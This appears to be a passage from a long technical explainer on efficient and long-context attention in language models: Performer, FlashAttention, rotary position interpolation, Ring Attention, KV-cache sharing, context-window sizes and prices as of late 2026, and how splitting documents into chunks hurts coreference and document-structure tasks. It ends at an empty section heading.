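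exp(q·k) = average over ω of exp(ω·q − |q|²/2) × exp(ω·k − |k|²/2)

where ω is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and q and k already include the division by √dₖ. One factor depends only on the query and the other only on the key. Performer draws m random vectors instead of averaging over all possible ones, and computes one feature from each.

The layer then multiplies the keys' features by the values to get an m × d table, and multiplies each query's features by that table. For 8,192 tokens, with d = 64 and m = 256, the table has 16,384 entries, compared with 67 million for the table of pairs. The amount of computation falls from n²d to nmd, a 32-fold reduction in this example.

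Every token contributes to the result, but the weights are only estimates. Choromanski and colleagues give a formula for the error. Relative to the true value, the root-mean-square error for one pair is

√((exp(|q + k|²) − 1) / m)

"Rethinking Attention with Performers" reports that its method is accurate for small weights, where an earlier version based on sines and cosines failed badly. But the method has large errors for strong matches. In the opening section's example, "she" and "Ana" had a scaled score of 2. For any pair with that score, |q + k|² is at least 8, so with 256 independent random vectors the error is at least 3.4 times the true value. Performer reduces the error somewhat by making the random vectors perpendicular to each other, and a trained model can learn to keep its query and key vectors short. Even so, the method is risky for tasks that depend on finding exactly the right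 name.

Small errors can also grow from layer to layer. When Choromanski and colleagues copied the weights of a trained transformer into a Performer, its accuracy at predicting words dropped to 7%, then recovered with further training that took a small fraction of the original amount. On PG-19, a collection of books, Performer's progress stalled when its random vectors stayed fixed during training, and it matched a standard transformer only when it redrew them periodically.

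The longest comparisons with other designs used images and proteins. On ImageNet-64, a 6-layer Performer matched a 12-layer Reformer. In a 36-layer model of protein sequences, Performer was as accurate as full attention, while Reformer and Linformer did clearly worse. On protein sequences joined to a length of 8,192 tokens, Performer reached an accuracy of about 24%, compared with 19% for a standard transformer. That comparison was uneven because Choromanski and colleagues had to use a much smaller standard transformer to fit it in memory.

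Performer can generate text, but Tay and colleagues warn that training it to do so can be several times slower than training a standard transformer. To hide later tokens, the layer must build its table one token at a time from left to right, while full attention processes all positions at once. Once trained, a Performer generates quickly because the table stays the same size, but this also means that a long document has to fit into the same 16,384 numbers as a short one.

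These results make it hard to tell which of the five designs was best. Tay and colleagues complain that most papers chose their own benchmarks, model sizes and training methods, so a better score might not come from the attention method. Independent tests on shared tasks later produced a different ranking.

### What current models have kept

The ideas of 2020 are now used mostly in combination. Local windows are the most common, and ModernBERT uses them in most of its layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a million-token context window. Every layer of the model uses local windows, and all but the first two can also reach distant text.

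Like Reformer, that part of the design aims to compare each query only with the keys that matter most to it. A small learned component, the indexer, scores the earlier text and picks 512 entries for the query. Reformer used random hashing to avoid scoring distant keys, whereas at least one of DeepSeek's indexers still scans everything before the current token, though with much less computation than attention would need. DeepSeek also trained the model with sparse attention from the beginning, which is consistent with Reformer's copying results, where models trained with hashing handled it far better than one trained without it.

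Linformer's idea of having fewer keys than tokens survives in a modified form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens into single entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 20 layers in the smaller version of that model read a store with one entry for every 128 tokens, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. Each entry covers one stretch of text rather than a mixture of the whole document, so the model can add entries as it generates, which Linformer could not do.

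## The case for full attention over a longer window

Supporters of full attention dispute the assumption, made by designers of efficient attention, that comparing every pair of tokens in a long text takes too many computing resources. They argue that most of the resources it used to take were avoidable. Since 2022, better software has removed the quadratic growth in memory without dropping or approximating any comparisons. Developers have also learned to extend a trained model's window with fairly little extra training.

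### FlashAttention

The main software advance, *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), came from examining how attention uses a graphics processor's memory. Nvidia's A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory, plus about 20 megabytes of memory on the chip itself that is roughly ten times as fast and is split among 108 units. Ordinary attention software writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. The processor spends much of its time waiting for these transfers.

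FlashAttention never writes the table. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values onto the chip, computes their scores, adds the result to the output and discards the scores. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over all the keys, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last block. The solution is a running softmax. For each query, the program keeps the highest score so far (m), the running total (ℓ) and the average of the values so far (o). When it reaches a key with score s and value v, it computes

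m′ = max(m, s)
ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + e^(s − m′)
o′ = (e^(m − m′) ℓ o + e^(s − m′) v) / ℓ′

Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the computer's number format. The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier total whenever a new highest score appears.

In the opening section's example, "she" had scaled scores of 2 with "Ana", 0 with "says" and 1 with itself. Suppose the values of these tokens are the single numbers 10, 30 and 20, and the program reaches "Ana" last.

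| Key | Score | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| says | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| she | 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 22.7 |
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 14.2 |

Ordinary softmax gives the same answer, since 0.67 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.24 × 20 = 14.2. The order of the keys makes no difference.

For a text of 65,536 tokens, one head's table has 4.3 billion scores, which take 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention stores only m and ℓ for each token, which take about half a megabyte in total at four bytes each, plus the output that any method has to store. The extra memory therefore grows linearly with the length of the text.

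FlashAttention's computation remains quadratic because it still computes every score. In training, it does slightly more work than ordinary software because it recomputes scores instead of storing them, much as Kitaev and colleagues did for the full-attention models they compared with Reformer. In a test using medium-sized GPT-2 settings and 1,024-token inputs, it performed 13% more operations but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that memory traffic also remains quadratic, though far smaller.

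FlashAttention weakened the practical case for the approximate-attention designs of 2020. Dao and colleagues found that many approximate methods save arithmetic but run no faster than full attention, because their inventors had ignored memory traffic. FlashAttention was the fastest method for inputs of up to 512 tokens, and some approximate methods overtook it between 512 and 1,024 tokens. At 65,536 tokens, it needed half as much memory as Linformer, and the other methods tested had already run out of memory. However, the same engineering helps sparse attention. A version of FlashAttention that skips some blocks of the attention matrix ran two to four times as fast as the exact version.

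Dao and colleagues also tested whether longer windows improve accuracy when the attention method stays the same. They trained a small GPT-2 with a window of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while earlier software needed 4.7 days for a window of 1,024. The longer window lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model choosing evenly among 18 tokens would have a perplexity of 18.

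Full attention over more text brought larger gains in document classification. A RoBERTa model's score on human rights cases rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. On hospital records, it rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, with a dip at 1,024.

Later versions of FlashAttention adapt to changes in hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell processors doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, so softmax became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 avoids the slow hardware unit for exponentials by approximating them very closely with polynomials, but it still compares every pair of tokens.

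The quadratic computation still dominates once the input is long enough. By the opening section's count, attention takes 4n²d operations per layer and everything else takes 24nd². A generator needs only half of the attention scores, which reduces the first count to 2n²d, so the two are equal at n = 12d. For a model with d = 4,096, a common size for small open models, that is about 49,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes about 20 times as many operations as the rest of the layer.

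Measured increases in training time are mild at moderate window lengths. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) used FlashAttention-2 to train a model with 259 million parameters (learned numbers) on 10 billion tokens. Training took 28 processor-hours with a window of 512 tokens, 41 with 8,192 and 83 with 32,768, so making the window 64 times as long about tripled the training time.

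### Rotary position encoding and interpolation

Faster attention does not help a model read longer documents if the model cannot handle positions beyond its training length. LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of open models, had a window of 2,048 tokens and used rotary position encoding, or RoPE. Su, who had attributed BERT's length limit to its position table, introduced RoPE with colleagues in 2021.

RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For every token further into the text, pair j turns by

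θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d) radians

where d is the size of the attention head. The dot product of two rotated pairs depends only on the difference between their angles, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has heads of size 128, and therefore 64 pairs per head. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest would need 54,000.

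RoPE has no fixed table of positions, so the software accepts any position, but the model fails at positions beyond its training range. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA's perplexity jumped from about 7 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, as bad as an untrained model's. At position 3,000, the model could not use evidence even from position 2,900, only 100 tokens earlier.

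Chen and colleagues explain this by treating the attention score as a sum of waves. In their example, the sum stays between −1 and 1 at every distance seen in training but exceeds 8,000 at greater distances. A single score that large would take nearly all of the softmax weight, leaving almost none for nearby text.

Position interpolation extends a window from L to L′ tokens by multiplying every position by L/L′ before applying RoPE, so that the new positions fit within the old range.

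Suppose Ruth Okafor's name is at position 300 and "she" is at position 3,000. The pair with j = 48 turns by 0.001 radians per token, so the two tokens differ by 2.7 radians. The largest difference in LLaMA's training was about 2.05 radians. Extending the window from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens halves every position, which puts the name at 150 and the pronoun at 1,500. The difference is then 1.35 radians, well within the range covered in training.

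But neighboring tokens are now half a position apart, a spacing that did not occur in the model's original training. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the interpolated models for another 1,000 steps. For comparison, they trained some models on longer inputs for 10,000 steps without changing the positions. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on a collection of books, for different amounts of text.

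| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Longer training only, to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Interpolated to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
| Interpolated to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

Interpolation worked much better than longer training alone. Even before the extra training, a model interpolated to 8,192 tokens had a perplexity below 20 at that length. After 200 training steps, its perplexity was lower than the original model's at 2,048 tokens.

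The extended model improved steadily up to 32,768 tokens, so it gained something from the additional text. But the improvement was small, and as with Reformer's results on Wikipedia text, good prediction is little evidence that the model could connect chapter 3 with chapter 28. A later section covers direct tests of accuracy at long lengths.

Interpolation also sometimes made the model slightly worse on short texts. On mathematical papers, perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose by 0.01 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues expected this because the same text occupies a narrower range of positions after interpolation.

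Later methods try not to squeeze all the pairs equally. *PoSE* (2023) describes one alternative, which changes the base of 10,000 in the RoPE formula and so slows some pairs more than others. *YaRN* (2023) blends this with ordinary interpolation in proportions that vary from pair to pair. The fast pairs can then keep most of their ability to distinguish neighboring words, while the slow ones stretch to cover the longer text.

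### Training on long texts

Chen and colleagues' 1,000 steps took little compute compared with LLaMA's original training, which suggests that developers can save compute by doing most of the training on short inputs and lengthening them near the end, as Google did with BERT. Uzunoglu and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI took a similar approach with OLMo 3, an open model that had a window of about 8,000 tokens through its second stage of training and about 65,000 after its third.

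Memory remains an obstacle to training on very long texts, even with FlashAttention. The software has to store every layer's output, because the next layer's attention needs the vectors of all the tokens. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, calculate that 100 million tokens would take over 1,000 gigabytes of memory even in a modest model with vectors of length 1,024. *E^2-LLM* (2024) objects that position interpolation requires training at the full target length, which uses a lot of memory, and that this training must be repeated for each new window.

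Ring Attention spreads one text over many processors. With eight processors, the 107,000-token novel from the earlier sections would work as follows:

1. Each processor receives about 13,400 consecutive tokens and computes their queries, keys and values.
2. It computes attention between its own queries and its own keys.
3. It sends its keys and values to the next processor in the ring and receives another set from the previous one.
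4. It computes attention between its own queries and the keys it has received, and updates the running softmax.
5. After seven transfers, every query has met every key that it is allowed to see, and each processor runs the feed-forward network on its own tokens.

Splitting a document into chunks loses the comparisons between them, which Ring Attention keeps. Its processors can each start with a different part of the text because the running softmax gives the same answer whatever order the parts come in.

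The transfers add no time if each one finishes while the processor is still calculating. For a block of c tokens, attention takes 4dc² operations and the transfer moves 4cd bytes. If a processor performs F operations and sends B bytes per second, c must be at least F/B for the calculation to last as long as the transfer. The minimum block is about 1,000 tokens for A100 processors with Nvidia's fast links and about 25,000 over a slower network connection, so the method suits very long texts better than moderately long ones.

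Liu and colleagues measured the longest text that fit in memory while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are in thousands of tokens.

| Hardware | Ordinary attention | Blockwise attention | Blockwise attention and feed-forward | Ring Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s | 2 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| 32 A100s | 4 | 64 | 128 | 4,096 |
| Large TPU v4 system | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8,192 |

With Ring Attention, the maximum length grows with the number of processors, so a developer with enough hardware can remove the memory limit, but the total computation doesn't shrink. These lengths are also memory limits and don't measure effective context.

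### The KV cache

Generating text raises another memory problem, the size of the KV cache. The cache stores a key and a value for every token in every layer and attention head (*MLKV*, 2024), so that the model does not have to recompute them for all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one.

Take a model with 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128, which stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. One token takes

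2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

or about half a megabyte. A 4,096-token text takes 2.1 gigabytes, and a million tokens take 524 gigabytes, more than six A100s can hold. A model of this shape has about 7 billion parameters, which take 14 gigabytes, so the cache outgrows the model itself at about 27,000 tokens. Each conversation also needs its own cache, unless several share the same opening text.

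The processor has to read the entire cache for every token it generates. Reading 524 gigabytes at the A100's top rate of two terabytes per second takes about a quarter of a second of processor time. FlashAttention doesn't help because it avoids storing the table of scores, while the cache contains the keys and values.

Sharing keys and values among heads makes the cache smaller. In multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in 2019, the heads in a layer keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a set. The table shows both applied to the example model.

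| Sets of keys and values per layer | Per token | 4,096 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no sharing) | 524 KB | 2.1 GB | 524 GB |
| 8 (groups of four heads) | 131 KB | 0.54 GB | 131 GB |
| 1 (all heads share) | 16 KB | 0.07 GB | 16 GB |

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve all of these figures.

Ainslie and colleagues converted Google's T5-XXL model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then training the model for another 5% of its original training steps. They tested it on summarization, translation and trivia questions.

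| Version | Average score | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| All heads share | 46.6 | 0.24 |

Splitting the heads into eight groups, each sharing one set of keys and values, gave nearly all of the speed of a single shared set and lost almost no accuracy. This is still full attention because every query meets every earlier token, but the heads have fewer distinct keys. The test inputs had at most 2,048 tokens, so the results don't show that sharing is harmless at a million tokens. Ainslie and colleagues also trained several models from scratch with a single shared set, and all of them diverged when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. The models with grouped sharing appeared stable.

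### Windows and prices in December 2026

Context windows grew quickly for a little over a year and then nearly stopped growing. Most of the dates and figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from the software developer Simon Willison, who has tracked long-context models on a blog since 2023.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| By October 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
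| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,048,576 (input) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 (input) |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |

The largest available window grew about 250-fold between late 2022 and early 2024. Since then, the leading companies have mostly stayed at about a million tokens, although Meta claimed 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Google had reported research results at that length in February 2024. The plateau is consistent with the arithmetic above, since both the cache and the quadratic computation are very large at a million tokens, but it could also mean that few customers need more.

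OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for a model released earlier in 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. According to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the November model has the same limits. That model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the entire request. An input of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.18, and one more token raises the price to $4.35. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a similar surcharge for the earlier model, with input priced at $10 per million tokens for short requests and $20 for long ones.

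Anthropic has dropped its surcharge on long prompts for at least some models. In August 2025 it charged double for input to Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a single per-token rate for the whole window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens and prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the newer model.

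At $8 per million tokens, reading the 107,000-token novel costs 86 cents. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text already in Fable 5.2's cache, so a second question about the same novel would cost about two cents for the novel's text. The discount is presumably this large because Anthropic keeps the keys and values from the first reading instead of computing them again.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses whether its current models use full attention, so their million-token windows are not evidence that full attention is practical at that length. Their prices are not good evidence either, because companies set prices partly to compete. OpenAI's surcharge would suggest that attention costs grow with length, but Anthropic's flat rate would suggest that they don't. Developers who publish their designs provide better evidence. DeepSeek uses sparse attention, while MiniMax, another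 Chinese company, has explained why it chose full attention for one of its models.

### Long training windows and short questions

People who argue for longer windows usually assume that training on longer texts does no harm. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, with seven window lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens. All the models used full attention and rotary encoding, and they trained each one on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window always contained more of the same book.

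Longer windows helped only up to a point. Scores on language-understanding tasks and multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Beyond those lengths, results got worse at all four model sizes. Models with longer windows also used more computation, so a comparison with equal computation would have favored short windows even more.

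Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model can reduce its errors in training either by storing knowledge in its parameters or by learning to look things up in the text before it. When the window holds plenty of relevant text, looking things up is easier, so the model stores less and does worse on questions that come without accompanying text.

A control experiment filled the longer windows with 512-token passages from different books. Window length then made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The control is less conclusive about the cause, because it also changed how varied the text was in each training step. At a window of 32,768 tokens, each step used 32 inputs, which came from about 32 places in the collection with continuous text and about 2,048 with mixed passages. The lower variety with continuous text could therefore account for some of the decline.

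A separate experiment supports their explanation more directly. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained existing Qwen3 models to answer questions in health, law, economics and psychology, with eight documents in front of each question. When later tested without documents, models trained with all eight from the question's own field scored 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than models trained with eight unrelated ones. The models trained with same-field documents also depended much more on whether the documents they were given were right.

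All the tests of window length used short inputs. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens, the language-understanding tasks 135, and the longest of the text-prediction sets about 500. The best training window was always between 15 and 32 times the average input length. The results therefore show that long training windows can make a model worse at short tasks, but they don't show this for long documents, for which the best window may be much longer.

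Most commercial models probably get their long windows late in training, and there is less evidence about models trained this way. Uzunoglu and colleagues took a 259-million-parameter model trained with 512-token inputs and continued training it on longer inputs, using a method related to position interpolation. They found the same pattern, but the extra training was a quarter as long as the original, a far larger share than in Chen and colleagues' extension of LLaMA.

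They also compared released models. The long-window versions of OLMo 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than the short-window versions in 20 of 23 statistical tests, again on tasks that need no long input. The long-window OLMo did better in one further comparison. The developers also gave the long-window versions additional training on other data. The losses may come from that training, the squeezed positions or the longer texts, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

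## What is lost when distant parts of a document are separated

A longer window is worth the extra computation only if a task requires the model to read more text at once than fits in a chunk. The results on topic labels suggest that many tasks do not. Coreference, document structure and questions about novels are harder tests because they often depend on passages many pages apart.

### How chunks break coreference

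A coreference program groups all the mentions of a person or thing into a chain. Suppose a program cuts a short version of the factory article into three chunks:

| Chunk | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth Okafor ran safety at the plant until March. She kept a log of every fault. |
| 2 | Dana Reyes took over in April. She stopped the log. |
| 3 | The former safety chief objected. She had signed the last report. |

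Okafor's chain should have four mentions, two in chunk 1 and two in chunk 3. A model that reads each chunk alone can interpret "she" correctly every time and still end up with three women instead of two. A later step then has to identify the woman in chunk 3. Matching words will not help, because "the former safety chief" shares no word with either name. A program that picks the most recently mentioned woman will link her to Dana Reyes and record that Reyes signed the report.

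This wrong merge scores worse than no merge. B³, a standard measure of coreference, calculates precision and recall for each mention, then averages each over all six mentions. Precision is the share of the program's chain that belongs with the mention, and recall is the share of the correct chain that the program's chain includes.

| What the program does with chunk 3 | Precision | Recall | F-score |
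|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it as a separate woman | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Joins it to Reyes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Joins it to Okafor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OntoNotes, the best-known coreference collection, contains breaks of this kind because its creators cut long documents into parts to make annotation easier, and annotators treated each part as a separate document. For *LongtoNotes*, Shridhar, Monath and colleagues (2022) hired three annotators to rejoin the coreference chains, which took 400 hours. The annotators agreed on about 90% of their decisions.

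Programs did much worse at the same job. One that joined chains with matching nouns scored 61 out of 100 against the annotators' version, and an older rule-based system from Stanford scored 69. The exact gap means little because these scores and the agreement rate are different measures. A modern language model might do better than either program. Methods that only join chains also couldn't repair some of the breaks. In a sample of 500 mentions, Shridhar and colleagues found 17 that stood alone in their own part but belonged with a chain in another.

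Rejoining the parts of OntoNotes documents raised the average length of a broadcast conversation from 511 tokens to 4,071. A coreference model built on Longformer did about equally well with inputs of 384 and 4,096 tokens on the original dataset, but clearly better with the longer input on the rejoined documents. Longformer's gain on OntoNotes in 2020 was therefore tiny partly because splitting the documents had removed many of the links between distant mentions.

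Joshi, Levy and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, overlapping the segments, in *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (2019). On OntoNotes, BERT did no better with overlapping segments than with independent ones. In both versions, a later component could still link mentions from different segments, so the result concerns how much surrounding text BERT needs to represent a mention. It doesn't show that a program can ignore links between segments.

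### Long chains made of short links

Mentions of the same entity can form a chain that runs through a whole book, even though most are close to the previous one. In *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019) marked people, places and a few other kinds of entity in excerpts of about 2,000 words from 100 works of fiction. Half of the entities had their first and last mentions within 173 tokens of each other, but most mentions belonged to chains that spanned nearly the whole excerpt. For 95% of pronouns, the previous mention of the same entity was at most nine mentions back. The corresponding distance was 78 mentions for names and 101 for other nouns.

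A program with a small context window can follow a heroine from the first page to the last by linking each "she" to the one before. The method fails when she leaves the story for several chapters, or when the program links even one "she" to the wrong character.

Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, measured both kinds of failure in French fiction. They annotated the characters in three complete novels, averaging 95,000 tokens, and added them to a collection of 28 shorter texts. On average, 17,529 tokens separated a character's first mention from the last. BookCoref, an English collection from the same year, includes two fully annotated novels similar in length to the French ones.

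One program that links pronouns and nouns to earlier mentions looks back over at most 30 mentions for a pronoun and 300 for a name or other noun. It chose the wrong earlier mention in 12% of cases. The right one was out of reach in only about a sixth of these errors, so a longer reach alone would have fixed few of them.

However, a few wrong links can do a lot of damage in a long text. The table compares the program's scores on 2,000-token excerpts with its scores on the three novels. The program was given the correct mentions in both cases. MUC counts correct links, B³ is calculated as described above, and CEAF matches the program's whole chains with the correct ones. The usual overall score is the average of the three.

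| Text | MUC | B³ | CEAF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts of 2,000 tokens | 92.4 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Complete novels | 96.6 | 52.4 | 46.5 | 65.2 |

The program got a larger share of links right in the novels, but its overall score was 14 points lower. Cutting a chain of 1,000 mentions in half breaks only one of its 999 links, so MUC, which counts links, barely changes. But B³ recall, which measures how much of its chain each mention is still grouped with, falls to 50% for that chain.

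Bourgois and Poibeau recovered part of the loss without a longer window. If their program's decisions about nearby mentions show that "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" are the same man, it applies that conclusion to the whole book. For texts of more than 20,000 tokens, this raised B³ by 5 to 10 points. A list of equivalent names takes up very little space and can replace some of the benefit of reading the full text at once, but it would not have helped with a description such as "the former safety chief".

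### The 2026 shared task

The contest reported in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of coreference systems, with ten systems tested on 27 collections in 19 languages. This edition emphasized entities whose first and last mentions are many words apart. The 95th percentile of this distance is 8,708 words in a collection of Dutch novels and 11,583 in a collection of French novels and novel excerpts, although it is only 4,435 in the part of the French collection used for testing.

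The table shows seven of the systems. Scores are the average of MUC, B³ and CEAF.

| System | Maximum input in tokens | All 27 collections | French fiction | Dutch novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven models combined | 2,560 | 77.1 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| CorPipe, largest single model | 2,560 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 73.1 |
| LatticeNLP, trained Gemma 3 | 3,072 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| UWB, mainly trained Gemma 3 | 55,000 | 73.8 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
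| PortNLP, trained Qwen 3 | 4,096 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 72.9 |
| Stanza | 512 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 60.0 |
| Landcore, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples | 200,000 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 39.3 |

The systems with the longest inputs did not do best on long-range entities. Landcore had by far the largest window and the lowest scores in the table, but this is weak evidence against large windows because the systems were trained differently. Each collection has its own rules about what counts as a mention. Landcore's model had to learn them from a few examples in the prompt, while the others trained on thousands of annotated sentences. Landcore also did badly on collections of short documents, where no system needed a large window.

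UWB and LatticeNLP make a better comparison, because both trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 and their overall scores differ by only half a point. LatticeNLP tagged six sentences at a time, with its own earlier output as context. UWB could process most documents whole, but on the long fiction it used overlapping sliding windows to save computation. On the documents with the longest-range entities, UWB's score fell about 15 points while LatticeNLP's held steady. Novák and colleagues do not identify the cause. Both systems split these texts into pieces, so the result shows that how a system passes information between them matters a great deal.

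In the French test texts, the 95th percentile of range was 9,370 words for UWB's chains, more than twice the correct figure of 4,435. PortNLP and Stanza also produced chains that were too long, probably because they joined mentions of different characters. CorPipe and LatticeNLP had the highest scores, even though their chains were much too short. As in the example with Dana Reyes, breaking a chain seems to have lowered scores less than merging two people. This pattern did not hold for the Dutch novels, where UWB's chains were also too short.

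PortNLP carried forward a list of up to 30 entities, ranked by how often and how recently the text had mentioned them. A character who disappears for a few chapters could fall off this list. That might explain PortNLP's low score on the French texts, but not why it did well on the Dutch novels, which have even more entities per document.

The systems' methods explain CorPipe's lead more simply than an ability to read whole books does. CorPipe trains an encoder to choose an earlier mention for each new one, which suits chains made mostly of short links. The language models had to reproduce the text with tags marking each entity, so they could also lose points by altering a word or misplacing a tag. Even so, their deficit shrank from 13 points in 2025 to less than 3. CorPipe's best single model led LatticeNLP by only 1.9 points overall and trailed it on the Dutch novels. No team entered a large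 2026 model, so the contest does not show how well the strongest current models could do with a whole novel in context.

### Document structure

A document-structure tree is simpler than the discourse trees that Chen and colleagues used for retrieval. It records only which section each heading, paragraph, figure or caption belongs to. A retrieval program can use it to find where one topic ends and another begins. Its links can span many pages, since the heading of a 60-page section is the parent of a subsection near the section's end.

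*DOSA* (Li, Sowell and colleagues, 2026) builds such a tree chunk by chunk, and shows that a program can place the next item by remembering only the last item and everything that contains it. For example, suppose section 1 of a report contains 1.1 and 1.2, section 2 contains 2.1, and the last item so far is a figure in 2.1. The next item might be a caption for the figure, a paragraph of 2.1, a new subsection 2.2 or a new section 3, so its parent must be the figure, 2.1, section 2 or the report itself. It cannot belong to 1.2, because it would then have come before section 2 in the reading order.

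Li and colleagues prove that this holds for any document whose items form a tree in reading order. The parent of a new item is always on the latest branch, which runs from the root to the last item read, so the program needs to carry forward only as many entries as the tree has levels, however long the document is. Linguists have proposed a similar rule for discourse trees, the right-frontier constraint, under which a new sentence normally attaches to either the previous sentence or a larger passage containing that sentence.

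The proof assumes that the tree so far is correct. Because a real program makes mistakes, the final version of DOSA also keeps items from neighboring branches, up to a fixed number. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on documents from the DocHieNet collection too long for one chunk of 256 items. Link accuracy is an F-score, and tree similarity depends on how many changes are needed to turn the program's tree into the correct one.

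| What the program carries forward | Link accuracy | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 | 56.3 |
| The last 16 items | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| The latest branch | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| The latest branch and its neighbors, up to 16 items | 84.0 | 73.7 |

Processing the chunks separately lowered link accuracy by only 2.4 points but tree similarity by 17. Few links cross from one chunk to another, but one wrong link near the top of the tree can put a whole section in the wrong place. Similarly, in the French novels, a few broken links ruined otherwise good chains. Keeping only the last 16 items in memory worked poorly because they may all be paragraphs of one subsection. Enlarging DOSA's memory from 16 items to 32 did not help.

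DOSA is the best evidence in this section that a compact memory can replace reading the full document. It scored 76.8 for tree similarity on the whole of DocHieNet, compared with 57.8 for GPT-5.2 and 47.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both received the page images and text of each document. But DOSA was trained on this collection, while the language models were given only instructions and examples. A fairer test would train the same network with access to all of a document's items at once, which Li and colleagues did not do.

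Mistakes in the memory also carry over to later chunks. DOSA's link accuracy on a document's second chunk was 85.7 when it started with the correct tree for the first chunk, and 80.6 when it started with its own tree. DOSA cannot go back and correct an early decision when later pages contradict it.

More importantly, the proof covers only links that form a tree. DOSA does not handle references from one part of a document to another. In the contract from the opening section, clause 4 depends on the definition of Material Breach in clause 31, but the two clauses are on different branches. By the time the program reaches clause 31, it may have dropped clause 4 from memory.

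### Claims about novels

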